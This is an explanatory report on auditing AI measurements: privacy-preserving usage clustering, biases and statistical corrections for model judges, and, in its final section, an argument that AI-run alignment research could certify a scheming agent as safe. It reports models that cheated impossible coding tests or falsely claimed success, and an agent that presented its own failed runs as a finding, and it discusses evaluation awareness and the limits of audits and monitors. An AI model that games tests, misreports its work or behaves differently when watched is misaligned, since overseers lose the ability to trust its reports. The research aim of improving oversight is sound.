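Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a tool that finds categories as well as counting them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). A Claude model summarises each conversation without private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model gives each cluster a title and description. The tool discards clusters with too few conversations or users, and a final check by a model removes any that still contain private information.

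Tamkin and colleagues say they chose this design because conversations contain personal and business secrets, reading them can distress reviewers, and there are far too many for people to read. They add that competition discourages companies from publishing usage data. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

Unlike the ChatGPT study, this one included a check on the company's own traffic. Staff read 200 Claude conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Half of the 200 were conversations that safety software had flagged, and the other half were chosen at random. The random half is a better guide to ordinary use, and its accuracy was 93%, with a margin of about 5 points either way. Staff also reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found about 3% doubtful.

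The team then tested the whole process on 19,476 invented conversations spread over 20 broad topics. The tool put 94% of them in the right topic. For invented conversations about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%.

These are good results for common topics, but a small error rate can still greatly inflate the measured share of a rare one. If the 6% of conversations that were misclassified were spread evenly over the other 19 topics, each topic would gain about 0.3% of all conversations. A topic that made up 0.1% of the traffic would appear as 0.4%. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the tool is not useful for identifying rare behaviour. The minimum cluster size also removes small groups, so some rare topics may not appear at all.

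### Outside researchers who could not read the data

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude's users through the same tool, now called Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use, and that what they publish often addresses their own questions rather than other people's. The groups came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations and received only the categories and counts.

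Claude's answers depend on how the researcher words a question, and Anthropic's teams revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, because every new set of results from Claude's traffic would have needed a privacy review before they could see it. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Tamkin and colleagues had already found that WildChat was unusual in having many requests to write prompts for an image generator. WildChat resembles the roadside crop labels from Kenya, which came from easy-to-reach places and made the map look better than it probably was.

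Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. In one case, staff withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because they strongly suspected that the question's wording had made the descriptions misleading. They had to infer this from the output, so they could easily have missed a mistake that produced plausible categories.

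Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) advises against treating cluster sizes as precise measurements, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. It recommends fixed categories to anyone who wants to estimate prevalence. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. The instructions for describing clusters also favour recall over precision where harm is concerned, so sound legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice".

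The published accuracy figures of 93% and 96% cover only the topic of a conversation. The earlier work did not validate Claude's judgements of a user's emotions or of its own behaviour, both of which the Oxford study examined. The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks to AI, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The accuracy figures don't apply to this finding either, because whether a task is consequential is a judgement rather than a topic.

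METR did compare some of Claude's judgements with known answers. It asked Claude how long programming tasks would take without AI, and found that the estimates correlated with the times developers had needed in an earlier study. A correlation suggests that the estimates can help rank tasks, but it doesn't show that their total is right. If every estimate were twice the true time, the correlation would still be perfect, but the apparent speed-up (time without AI divided by time with it) would double.

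### What an audit of private conversations would take

The method used for maps would also work for these company statistics, although this is an inference from the mapping literature. The company would draw conversations at random from its own traffic, with extra ones from rare categories. Trained readers would label them without seeing the machine's labels, and the company would publish the error matrix and a corrected estimate with its confidence interval. The published counts would reveal little about any user, but having people read the conversations would invade users' privacy.

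For common categories, people might need to read relatively few messages. If GPT-5 and a human reader agreed 90% of the time on whether a message concerned work, having a person read 400 randomly chosen messages would give a PPI estimate with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

The distress figures would need far more checking. Clinicians could read the conversations of 500 flagged users and estimate the share of correct flags to within about 4 points, which would show how much of the 0.15% is false. Estimating how many cases were missed is harder. If clinicians read a week of conversations from 6,000 unflagged users and found nobody in distress, the share of missed users could still be 0.05%, or 400,000 people out of 800 million. Nearly all the people whose conversations they read would have given no sign of trouble. Sampling by risk score, as Pinterest does, would reduce the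 number of readings as long as the scores helped identify the missed cases.

Companies could ask users for permission, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse, for example by being less likely to discuss suicide. Even a random sample of volunteers supports conclusions only about people who volunteer. For METR's study, Anthropic drew conversations only from people who had let the company use their data to improve its models.

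Another option is to have a second model do the reading. Tamkin and colleagues did something similar when they looked for gaps in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They treated a Claude model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was as the truth. They had some evidence that the ratings were reliable, which correlated at 0.84 with those of staff who read the same 200 conversations. But if both models misread the same slang or veiled threat, their labels will match and the audit will record no error.

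The remaining possibility is to have a small group read conversations under strict controls. Anthropic already allows a few authorised employees to read conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing its rules, and its staff read 200 for the accuracy check. It has also brought in researchers from Imperial College London to test its privacy protections. They spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published clusters and failed. Outside auditors testing accuracy would have to see the conversations as well as the clusters.

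## Language models that grade other models' answers

Developers use language models to label what people write and to grade other models' answers. A judge model reads the question, the answer and any grading instructions, then returns a verdict such as "correct" or "better than the other answer". Software then averages thousands of verdicts into one score, such as 82% correct or a 55% win rate against another model. Like pixel counting in satellite mapping, this method adds up machine labels without correcting their errors.

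According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers turned to judge models because human grading is slow and expensive, human graders disagree, and older automatic measures capture meaning poorly. Developers also use the verdicts to filter synthetic training data and to reward models during training, so a judge's mistakes can affect a model's behavior as well as its ranking.

### How a good judge can rank models backwards

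*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) lists known biases in judge models, which tend to favour their own answers, longer answers and answers that contain lists, regardless of quality. The order of the choices can also affect their judgments.

Let b be the share of answers that are really correct, p the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The error in the score is then

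(1 − q) × (1 − b) − (1 − p) × b.

The error in a model's score is the share of answers the grader wrongly marks correct (commission) minus the share it wrongly marks incorrect (omission), the same difference that biases a map's total. This error depends on the model being graded, so it can make the ranking wrong, whereas an equal error for every model would not.

Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and it knows the right answer to 80 of them. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 others, and model B is right on those 80 and 15 others. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers wrong and incorrect answers right. It therefore gives A 95 points and B 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

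Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when the graded models are right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't meet that condition exactly. But when Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, graded the test's top ten models, it ranked them badly out of order.

Evaluators often defend a judge model by reporting how often it agrees with people. A judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a score by as much as 15 points, so it is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if they are more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by a few points, and guaranteeing their ranking would take more than 99% agreement.

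### Work that Epoch AI graded by hand

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models did on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. People graded the results in November 2026, and no model met the standard the group expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A judge with that preference would repeat the same mistake, so grading more answers would not average it out.

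*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an October report on an earlier round, explains the grading. The graders use the rubric they would apply to an employee, and a model's score is the average share of rubric items its work meets. The next table compares these scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The October index scores come from *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee).

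| Round and model | Benchmark index | Rubric items met |
|---|---|---|
| October, GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 65% |
| October, Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 65% |
| November, GPT-6.2 Astra | Roughly tied for first | 65% |
| November, Claude Fable 5.2 | Roughly tied for first | 82% |

In October the two leading models were nearly level on both the index and the hand grades. In November they were still nearly level on the index, but their hand grades were 17 points apart.

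Hand grading can also catch mistakes that aren't visible in a finished report. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low, so 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge that read only the report might well have accepted that finding.

The hand-graded scores also have weaknesses. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and these were not a random sample of office work. Hong and colleagues also dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably. If 11 equally weighted tasks averaged 65%, adding a twelfth with a score of 100% would raise the average to 68%. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult, but it makes later scores lower than they would be on the original tasks.

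### Sorting answers by the model's own confidence

An evaluator can also have people, instead of a judge model, check a random sample of the answers. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (October 2026) make such a sample more efficient by using the confidence that a model states in each answer. Models answered 8,000 text questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro, and gave each answer a probability of being correct. The researchers sorted the answers into strata by that probability and applied the stratified estimator to a random sample from each stratum.

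The models' confidence was often badly calibrated, meaning that it didn't match how often they were right. On the image questions, all eight models were overconfident, by up to 60 percentage points. But the estimate uses the stated probabilities only to define the strata, as it would use a poor map, and the sizes of the strata are known exactly.

Suppose a model is 95% confident in 8,000 of its answers and 50% confident in another 2,000, but only 75% of the first group and 40% of the second are correct. Averaging its confidence across all 10,000 answers gives an estimated accuracy of 86%. An auditor who samples each group will, on average, find the correct rates of 75% and 40%. Weighting those rates by group size gives the true accuracy, 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 40% = 68%.

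The team knew all the correct answers, so it could simulate 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5, whose accuracy on the text questions was 80.5%. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when each stratum's share of the sample matched its share of the answers. A simple random sample of the same size would give about 2.8 points, so stratifying by confidence reduced the error about as much as adding 50 labels would. Most answers fell into one or two strata, so taking equal numbers from every stratum raised the typical error to 4.6 points, about what a simple random sample of 75 labels would give.

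Checking 200 of 8,000 answers reveals very little about any of the other 7,800. Choi and colleagues calculate bounds on the accuracy by assuming first that every unaudited answer is wrong, and then that every one is right. If 161 of the 200 audited answers are correct, the accuracy of all 8,000 could be anywhere from 2.0% to 99.5%. The auditor can claim a much narrower margin of about 5 points only because the 200 answers were drawn at random. If the auditor had chosen them for convenience, the labels would establish only the wide bounds without further assumptions.

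The study also gives a guarantee that holds whatever the true accuracy is. With proportional allocation, the chance of missing the truth by ε or more is at most

2 × exp(−2 × n × ε²),

where n is the number of audited answers. To be at least 95% sure of an error below 5 points, the auditor needs 738 labels, compared with about 190 by the usual formula. In return, the guarantee still holds if the auditor happens to find no errors in a large stratum, which is where the usual interval became far too narrow in the deforestation example.

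### When a judge costs more than it saves

Choi and colleagues then compared direct auditing with spending the human labels on measuring a judge's error rates. They had eight models grade each other's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and graded model on each test, and corrected the scores with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Let θ be the graded model's true accuracy, s the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and f the share of incorrect ones that it accepts. For the same precision, the number of human labels needed with the judge, divided by the number needed in a simple random audit, is

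[θ × √(s × (1 − s)) + (1 − θ) × √(f × (1 − f))]² ÷ [θ × (1 − θ) × (s − f)²].

The judge saves labels only if this ratio is below 1, which was true of 6 of the 56 pairs on the text questions and none on the image questions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet using it would take four times as many labels as auditing the answers directly. The largest saving was about 31% of the labels, when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

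Even for those six pairs, using the judge saves money only if a human label costs more than the break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. These figures are favourable to the judge because they leave out the cost of finding enough incorrect answers to measure f.

However, the Rogan–Gladen correction makes poor use of a judge. On the image questions, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, and its verdicts were right 70% of the time. These rates imply that the graded models were correct about 41% of the time and that the correction would need four times as many labels as a direct audit. With the same judge, tuned PPI would need about 20% fewer labels than a direct audit. The study therefore shows when this correction fails, but it doesn't show that judges are useless in the other 50 pairs.

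### Five ways to use the same verdicts

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues compared the uncorrected score, the Rogan–Gladen, plain PPI and tuned PPI corrections, and an efficient estimator, which has the lowest possible variance in large samples. For yes-or-no verdicts, the efficient estimator is the post-stratified estimate from the maize example, which is practically the same as tuned PPI.

In the simulations, a judge graded 2,000 answers and people graded 20, 100 or 200 of them. The true share of correct answers ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge was right 60% to 80% of the time. When the judge was equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, the uncorrected score was badly biased unless the true share was near 50%, as Czaplewski's formula predicts. The corrections removed nearly all the bias, although some remained with Rogan–Gladen when there were only 20 human labels. Tuned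 PPI and the efficient estimator typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI and, with a 60% accurate judge, about a tenth as wide as Rogan–Gladen.

The team also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The votes compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, in 414 to 494 contests each, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. The methods used a random 10% of the human votes, and the team repeated the draw 1,000 times. The intervals were meant to contain the true win rate 90% of the time.

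| Method | How often the interval contained the true win rate | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | From 0% to nearly always | Not compared |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 |
| Plain PPI | Slightly over 90% | 35 to 44 |
| Tuned PPI and efficient estimator | About 90% | 27 to 30 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that covers most of the scale is valid but gives the reader almost no information. Even with the best methods, the AI judges replaced few human votes, if any. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide, or a 95% interval 28 to 31 points wide. The conclusion holds whether the published widths are for 90% or 95% intervals.

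When the judge gives ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the efficient estimator can do better than tuned PPI because it estimates a separate average for each rating. For example, if answers rated 1, 2 and 3 have true average values of 1, 2 and 9, no single multiplier turns the ratings into the values. In the simulations, the efficient estimator gave narrower intervals with the correct coverage.

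### Why the saving is at most half

Dorner and colleagues explain why judges replace so few human labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true grades, even the best unbiased method with unlimited verdicts can cut the number of human labels needed by at most a fraction ρ². They prove that when the judge agrees with the true grades at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model is right, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

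When a judge grades no more accurately than the model answers, it makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly, the judge's 100 mistakes could be on right answers, wrong answers, or a mix of both.

| Wrong answers rejected (of 100) | Right answers rejected (of 900) | Agreement | Largest saving in human labels |
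|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | None |
| 50 | 50 | 90% | 20% |
| 100 | 100 | 90% | 44% |

If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the correct grades 90% of the time but provides no information about which answers are wrong. A judge with the same agreement that catches all 100 wrong answers also rejects 100 right ones, and only people can tell which of its 200 rejections are deserved.

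The proof assumes yes-or-no grades and a simple random sample of human labels. It also assumes that the evaluator must learn the judge's error rates from those labels and has no other way to predict which questions cause trouble. In tests on MMLU and the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two in every case but one, in which leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain was often much smaller, especially on MMLU.

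The later results mostly fit this limit. Even the best pair in the October 2026 study, a strong judge grading a weak model, saved less than half of the labels, though the correction was inefficient. For the Chatbot Arena votes, the judges' published error rates imply a saving of at most about a fifth of the labels.

A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades could multiply the value of the labels by up to four, rather than two. A judge can be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts also helps a little. Used this way, Llama 3.1 405B slightly more than doubled the value of the labels when it graded a model 5 points less accurate than itself. Stratified sampling could also help, but for leading models, a judge rarely more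 than doubled the value of the labels in a stratified sample.

### Putting limits on how bad a judge is

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the factor of two disappears if the evaluator already knows the judge's error rates. Suppose people grade 200 answers, a judge grades another 10,000, and ρ² is 0.3. Tuned PPI makes the 200 labels worth about 280. If the evaluator knew the exact error rates in advance, the same labels would be worth 3,200, because each extra verdict would add information about the model and no human labels would be needed to measure the judge's errors.

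Nobody knows these rates exactly, so the team's method, published in April 2026, assumes only that they lie within limits derived from the human labels. If people find 20 failures and the judge caught 16 of them, the method restricts the judge's true catch rate to between roughly 67% and 87%. It sets a similar limit on false alarms, then finds the failure rate and the two error rates within those limits that best fit all the labels and verdicts.

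The limits are 75% intervals, so they will sometimes exclude the true rate and introduce a small bias. Shen and colleagues accept this in return for less variation. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% on comments labelled for toxicity and on unsafe answers from a chatbot. Roughly 10% more human labels would achieve the same reduction. A version that sorts answers by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

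If the fixed limits are wrong, adding more labels doesn't reduce the bias, so an unbiased method eventually does better. As with rare posts, mistakes about the false alarm rate do the most harm. If 5% of answers fail, a one-point mistake about that rate shifts the estimate 19 times as far as a one-point mistake about the catch rate. Using limits from an earlier test could save more, but the judge may make different errors on a new model's answers.

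### What a new judge does to old scores

Suppose a model's true accuracy rises from 70% to 74% between two releases. The developer's old judge accepted 95% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. A newer, stricter judge accepts 92% of correct answers and 8% of incorrect ones.

| | Earlier model (true accuracy 70%) | Later model (true accuracy 74%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 72.5% | 75.5% |
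| New judge | 66.8% | 70.2% |

If the developer switched to a better judge between the releases, the published score would fall from 72.5% to 70.2% even though the model had improved. The opposite happened in the European logging dispute, where a better detector made an increase look larger.

In the Chatbot Arena contests between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini's uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate, while GPT-5.2's nearly always did. GPT-4o-mini overestimated Claude's win rate, so switching the grader to GPT-5.2 would have made Claude appear to get worse even if its answers stayed the same.

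Grading the earlier answers again with the new judge removes the false drop. In the example, the result is a rise from 66.8% to 70.2%, close to the real rise of 4 points. But this works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models. If the later model writes longer answers and the judge favours length, part of the apparent rise will be false. As in the logging dispute, the safest remedy is a fresh sample of human labels for each model. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the related problem of whether judges trained for grading remain useful as the models they grade change.

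Human grading can also produce an inconsistent series. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to grade models on executives' decisions, warns that a different group of experts would give different numbers. Adding newer models becomes harder as the original experts become unavailable. A model's score on a combined index can also change. Lee put Fable 5.1 at 164 on Epoch's index, and Mantell and Stewart later put it at 166.

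### What to publish with a score

These studies and the mapping protocol suggest what readers need to interpret a judge's score, although the specific recommendations here are inferences. An evaluator should name the exact version of the judge and publish its instructions, since changing either can change the score. The evaluator should also report the corrected score and its interval next to the uncorrected score, along with the number of human labels and how the answers to check were chosen. When the judge changes, the evaluator should publish both judges' scores on the same answers.

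Each graded model also needs its own error matrix, because the judge may treat one model's answers differently from another's.

Readers should also know who made the reference labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with the reference scores for 54 sets of computer code. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The agreement figures therefore mostly compare one model's scores with another's, which the paper describes as a real weakness. All the models came from the same family, so they may make the same mistakes.

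Human labels can be wrong too, as with the crop interpreters in war zones. Choi and colleagues point out that one human label per answer can't determine a model's true accuracy without further assumptions or independent evidence of how often the graders are right.

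## Safety assessments built on AI research that people cannot judge

Developers use AI agents for some work that has no answer key, including alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The results of this research are harder to check than exam answers, which have a key, or pairs of chatbot replies, which a careful reader can usually rank. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (May 2026), argues that alignment research done by AI agents could convince a company that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

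### The argument, premise by premise

The paper considers a plan in which a company uses human researchers and its current agents to study its next, more capable agent. The company combines the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor.

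Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent isn't scheming. They set aside deliberate sabotage, and also the case where the research fails and everybody knows it. Their argument has five premises.

1. The assessment must be calibrated as well as reassuring. If a company put the risk at 1% for many systems, about one in 100 of them should turn out to be scheming.
2. Producing it involves "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
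3. People will make systematic errors on these tasks that reviewers miss, and so will agents trained on people's judgements.
4. Such errors are likely to be harder to find in AI research than in human research.
5. Researchers can't rely on trial and error to expose the mistakes, because the first clear sign of one could be a catastrophe.

They conclude that agents must do these tasks reliably the first time, and that nobody yet has a dependable way to train them to.

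A fuzzy task can be easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't write down a rule for it. Alignment is harder to supervise because researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. They study substitutes instead, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on models deliberately given a flaw. Somebody then has to judge how much can be inferred about the real system from a result on the substitute.

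Scientists have made such judgements badly before. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, a substance that 19th-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Their error did no serious harm in the meantime, but a company that trusts a mistaken safety assessment may deploy the system before anyone finds the mistake.

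The fifth premise is weaker if dangerous flaws usually appear first in milder forms, since developers could then learn from small failures. The paper accepts that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, but argues that methods tested on these models may stop working on systems more capable than people.

The fourth premise is a prediction, and the paper supports it with reasons rather than a measured comparison. Agents may make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Agents can produce more papers than reviewers have time to read, and some of their arguments may be beyond human understanding. Copies of one model also share the same weaknesses. Finally, developers train agents to win human approval. Suppose agents make 100 serious errors in a year and reviewers catch 80. After training on the reviewers' objections, new agents make 40 errors, of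 which reviewers catch 10. Reviewers see errors fall from 80 to 10, but the errors they miss rise from 20 to 30. With other figures, the missed errors would fall too, and reviewers couldn't tell which had happened.

The paper also cites developers' figures for coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. These rates show that models can present bad work as good. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't measure how often errors go unnoticed when nobody knows the answer.

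### Ten sound papers and a wrong conclusion

Researchers can also make errors when they combine results, even if every result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a company starts with even odds that the agent is scheming, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which puts the risk at about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass all ten tests as easily as a harmless one. The odds against scheming are then

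1 ÷ (0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1),

or about 10 to 1, and the risk is about 9%. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would leave it at 9%.

An auditor who drew some of these papers at random and checked them thoroughly would find nothing wrong, because the mistaken assumption of independence appears only in the final assessment. The company could base its assessment on a few key papers to make the links between them easier to see, but if an agent chose those papers, the company would be trusting the agent's judgement about which ones matter.

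Some links are easy to spot, such as a technique used in two papers. Others are hidden in the agents' common training or in biases that human reviewers share. The links can also change suddenly if a new agent gains an ability that many earlier papers had assumed it lacked.

### What a sampling audit needs

The mapping audits relied on five conditions, some so easily met that map auditors seldom have to think about them. The table compares all five with the case that Bowkis and colleagues describe. The comparison is an inference and does not appear in their paper.

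| Condition | Satellite map | AI safety research | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete list of units | Every pixel is on the map | Possible for logged work, impossible for a future system's behaviour | Partial |
| Random selection by the auditor | Normal practice | Possible if the company opens the whole list | Yes, by agreement |
| Reference labels better than the machine's | Sharper images or field visits | Available for many coding and mathematical tasks, doubtful for fuzzy ones | Partial and unproven |
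| Units that don't react to being checked | Always true | Doubtful in staged tests | Partial |
| A question about an average | Hectares of forest lost | True of error rates, false of one catastrophe or one final assessment | None from sampling |

The list has to cover training and internal use as well as the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. If the list left out these earlier stages, they would have no chance of selection, like land hidden by cloud. Even a complete log contains only past behaviour, so an auditor who applies its error rate to the next agent is assuming that the new agent will behave like the logged one.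 The same kind of assumption failed when the European forest map changed.

Without good reference labels, a larger sample gives false confidence, as it did with the crop interpreters. Suppose 5% of research results contain a serious error, and reviewers recognise one in five of these errors and raise no false alarms. A random sample of 10,000 results would then give an estimated error rate of about 1%, with an interval from 0.8% to 1.2%.

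An AI model may notice that it is being tested, whereas a field of maize looks the same whether or not an auditor plans to visit. Apollo Research lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of testing, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI which showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what models do. Auditors can avoid part of the problem by sampling ordinary work after an agent has finished it, so that nothing distinguishes the selected tasks from the rest while the agent is working. But ordinary work may not include the situations that matter most to a safety assessment, which are those where the agent could do great harm.

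### No failures in 3,000 checks

Suppose auditors draw 3,000 outputs at random from a billion, judge every one correctly and find no dangerous failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when r is about 0.1%, so the auditors can be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that. For any large number of checks n that finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ n, the rule used in the audit of job postings.

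A failure rate of 0.1% would be excellent for many purposes, but in a billion outputs it allows a million failures. The next table shows how many random checks without a single failure the auditors would need to rule out smaller numbers of failures with the same confidence.

| Failures to rule out, in a billion outputs | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 or more | 3,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 3 million |
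| 10 or more | 259 million |
| Even one | 950 million |

To rule out a single failure, the auditors would have to check 95% of everything, at which point sampling has lost its purpose.

If reviewers recognise only a share s of the failures they see, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × s). If s is 20%, a clean sample of 3,000 is consistent with up to five million failures instead of one million. If nobody knows s, the sample gives no limit.

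Risk scores, which made Pinterest's daily sample efficient, help less here. Suppose an automatic monitor flags a million of a billion outputs, and people check every flagged one. The other 999 million still need their own sample, and finding no failures in a sample of 3,000 would still be consistent with almost a million failures among them. To find rare failures, investigators have to search where they expect them. One confirmed failure disproves a claim that there are none, but if investigators find nothing, they can't estimate the failure rate, because they didn't choose where to look at random.

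### Repairs for labels that people cannot give

An AI assistant improved people's answers in Anthropic's 2022 trial, which the researchers could measure because they had an answer key. Raters of safety research have no such key, and their assistant may share the weaknesses of the agent it is checking.

Suppose a set of papers contains 100 errors, and a human reviewer and an AI assistant each find 60. If they find errors independently, about 36 will be the same, and together they will find about 84. An auditor could then estimate the total from the overlap, since 60 × 60 ÷ 36 is 100. But if the reviewer and the assistant tend to notice the same things and 57 of their finds are the same, together they will find only 63 errors, and the same formula will put the total at about 63. The auditor would conclude that they had missed almost nothing, although they had missed 37 errors.

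Bowkis and colleagues also suggest choosing and training reviewers more carefully, requiring agents to point out their important decisions, and having experts deliberate in a structured way. They expect these measures to help but not to be enough.

**Debate.** Two AI agents argue for opposite answers while a human judges. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because each agent has a reason to attack the other's weakest step, and the judge may need to settle only that step. This works best for a chain of deductions, where one false step invalidates the argument. A safety assessment, however, is a probability based on many overlapping pieces of evidence. In the ten-paper example, a judge could examine any single paper and rightly find it sound. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing forms of debate are unsuitable for evaluating such assessments. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote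 the paper, helped propose debate in 2018.

People can also break a difficult judgement into smaller ones, check those and combine the answers. This gives an auditor more units to sample, many of them easy to label. For example, an auditor can check whether a piece of code ran the experiment the paper describes. Experts may still disagree about other parts, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the next agent. Small errors can also accumulate. If a conclusion depends on 50 independent judgements, each with a 98% chance of being right, there is only a 36% chance that all of them are.

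Splitting is still worthwhile if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say how far this is true for alignment is an open question. They also point out that existing methods don't combine correlated answers well. One idea they mention, from research on safety-critical systems, is to draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which. The network would show the theory shared by the ten papers if someone had thought to include it.

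They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the score. A high score would show only that the new studies preserve the original conclusions, which could still be wrong.

**Computer-checked proofs.** A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from stated rules. Where it applies, it is better than any human reviewer because it rejects false proofs, however persuasive they are. It can also check every proof, so sampling is unnecessary.

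A proof removes one source of error, but choosing the right theorem to prove still takes fuzzy judgement. A developer might prove that a model never produces a certain kind of output, given certain assumptions about its inputs. People would still have to judge whether that output captures what they mean by harm and whether the assumptions hold in use.

### Success on the tasks people can check

Another approach is to train and test agents on tasks that people can check, and hope that their skill carries over to the rest. But checkable tasks are not a random sample of all tasks. Suppose people can check 80% of an agent's research tasks, and the agent does 95% of those correctly. Its accuracy over all tasks could be anything from 76% to 96%, depending on how many of the other 20% it does correctly. Neither checking more of the checkable tasks nor weighting the results would narrow that range,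 just as weighting cannot make up for fields that crop surveyors never visited.

The agent may well do worse on the unchecked tasks. Bowkis and colleagues observe that cheating and overstated results seem to become more common as tasks get harder. They also reject a common argument for optimism, that models trained largely on checkable problems have become good at fuzzy tasks such as writing. People can judge writing fairly well, so developers could train models on those judgements directly.

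They give the example of an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design a better one. The training can only be as good as those tests. If the tests measure how well a model recites rules about honesty, the agent will learn to predict recitation.

Researchers can get some of the missing labels by other means. They can give non-specialists a task that specialists know how to judge, as in the 2022 trial, and measure which kinds of help improve the non-specialists' answers. They can also give agents a real research problem that people solved only after the agents' training data ended, so the correct result is known but isn't in that data. Both methods give trustworthy labels for hard judgements, but neither gives a random sample, and the problems people eventually solved may be easier than those they didn't.

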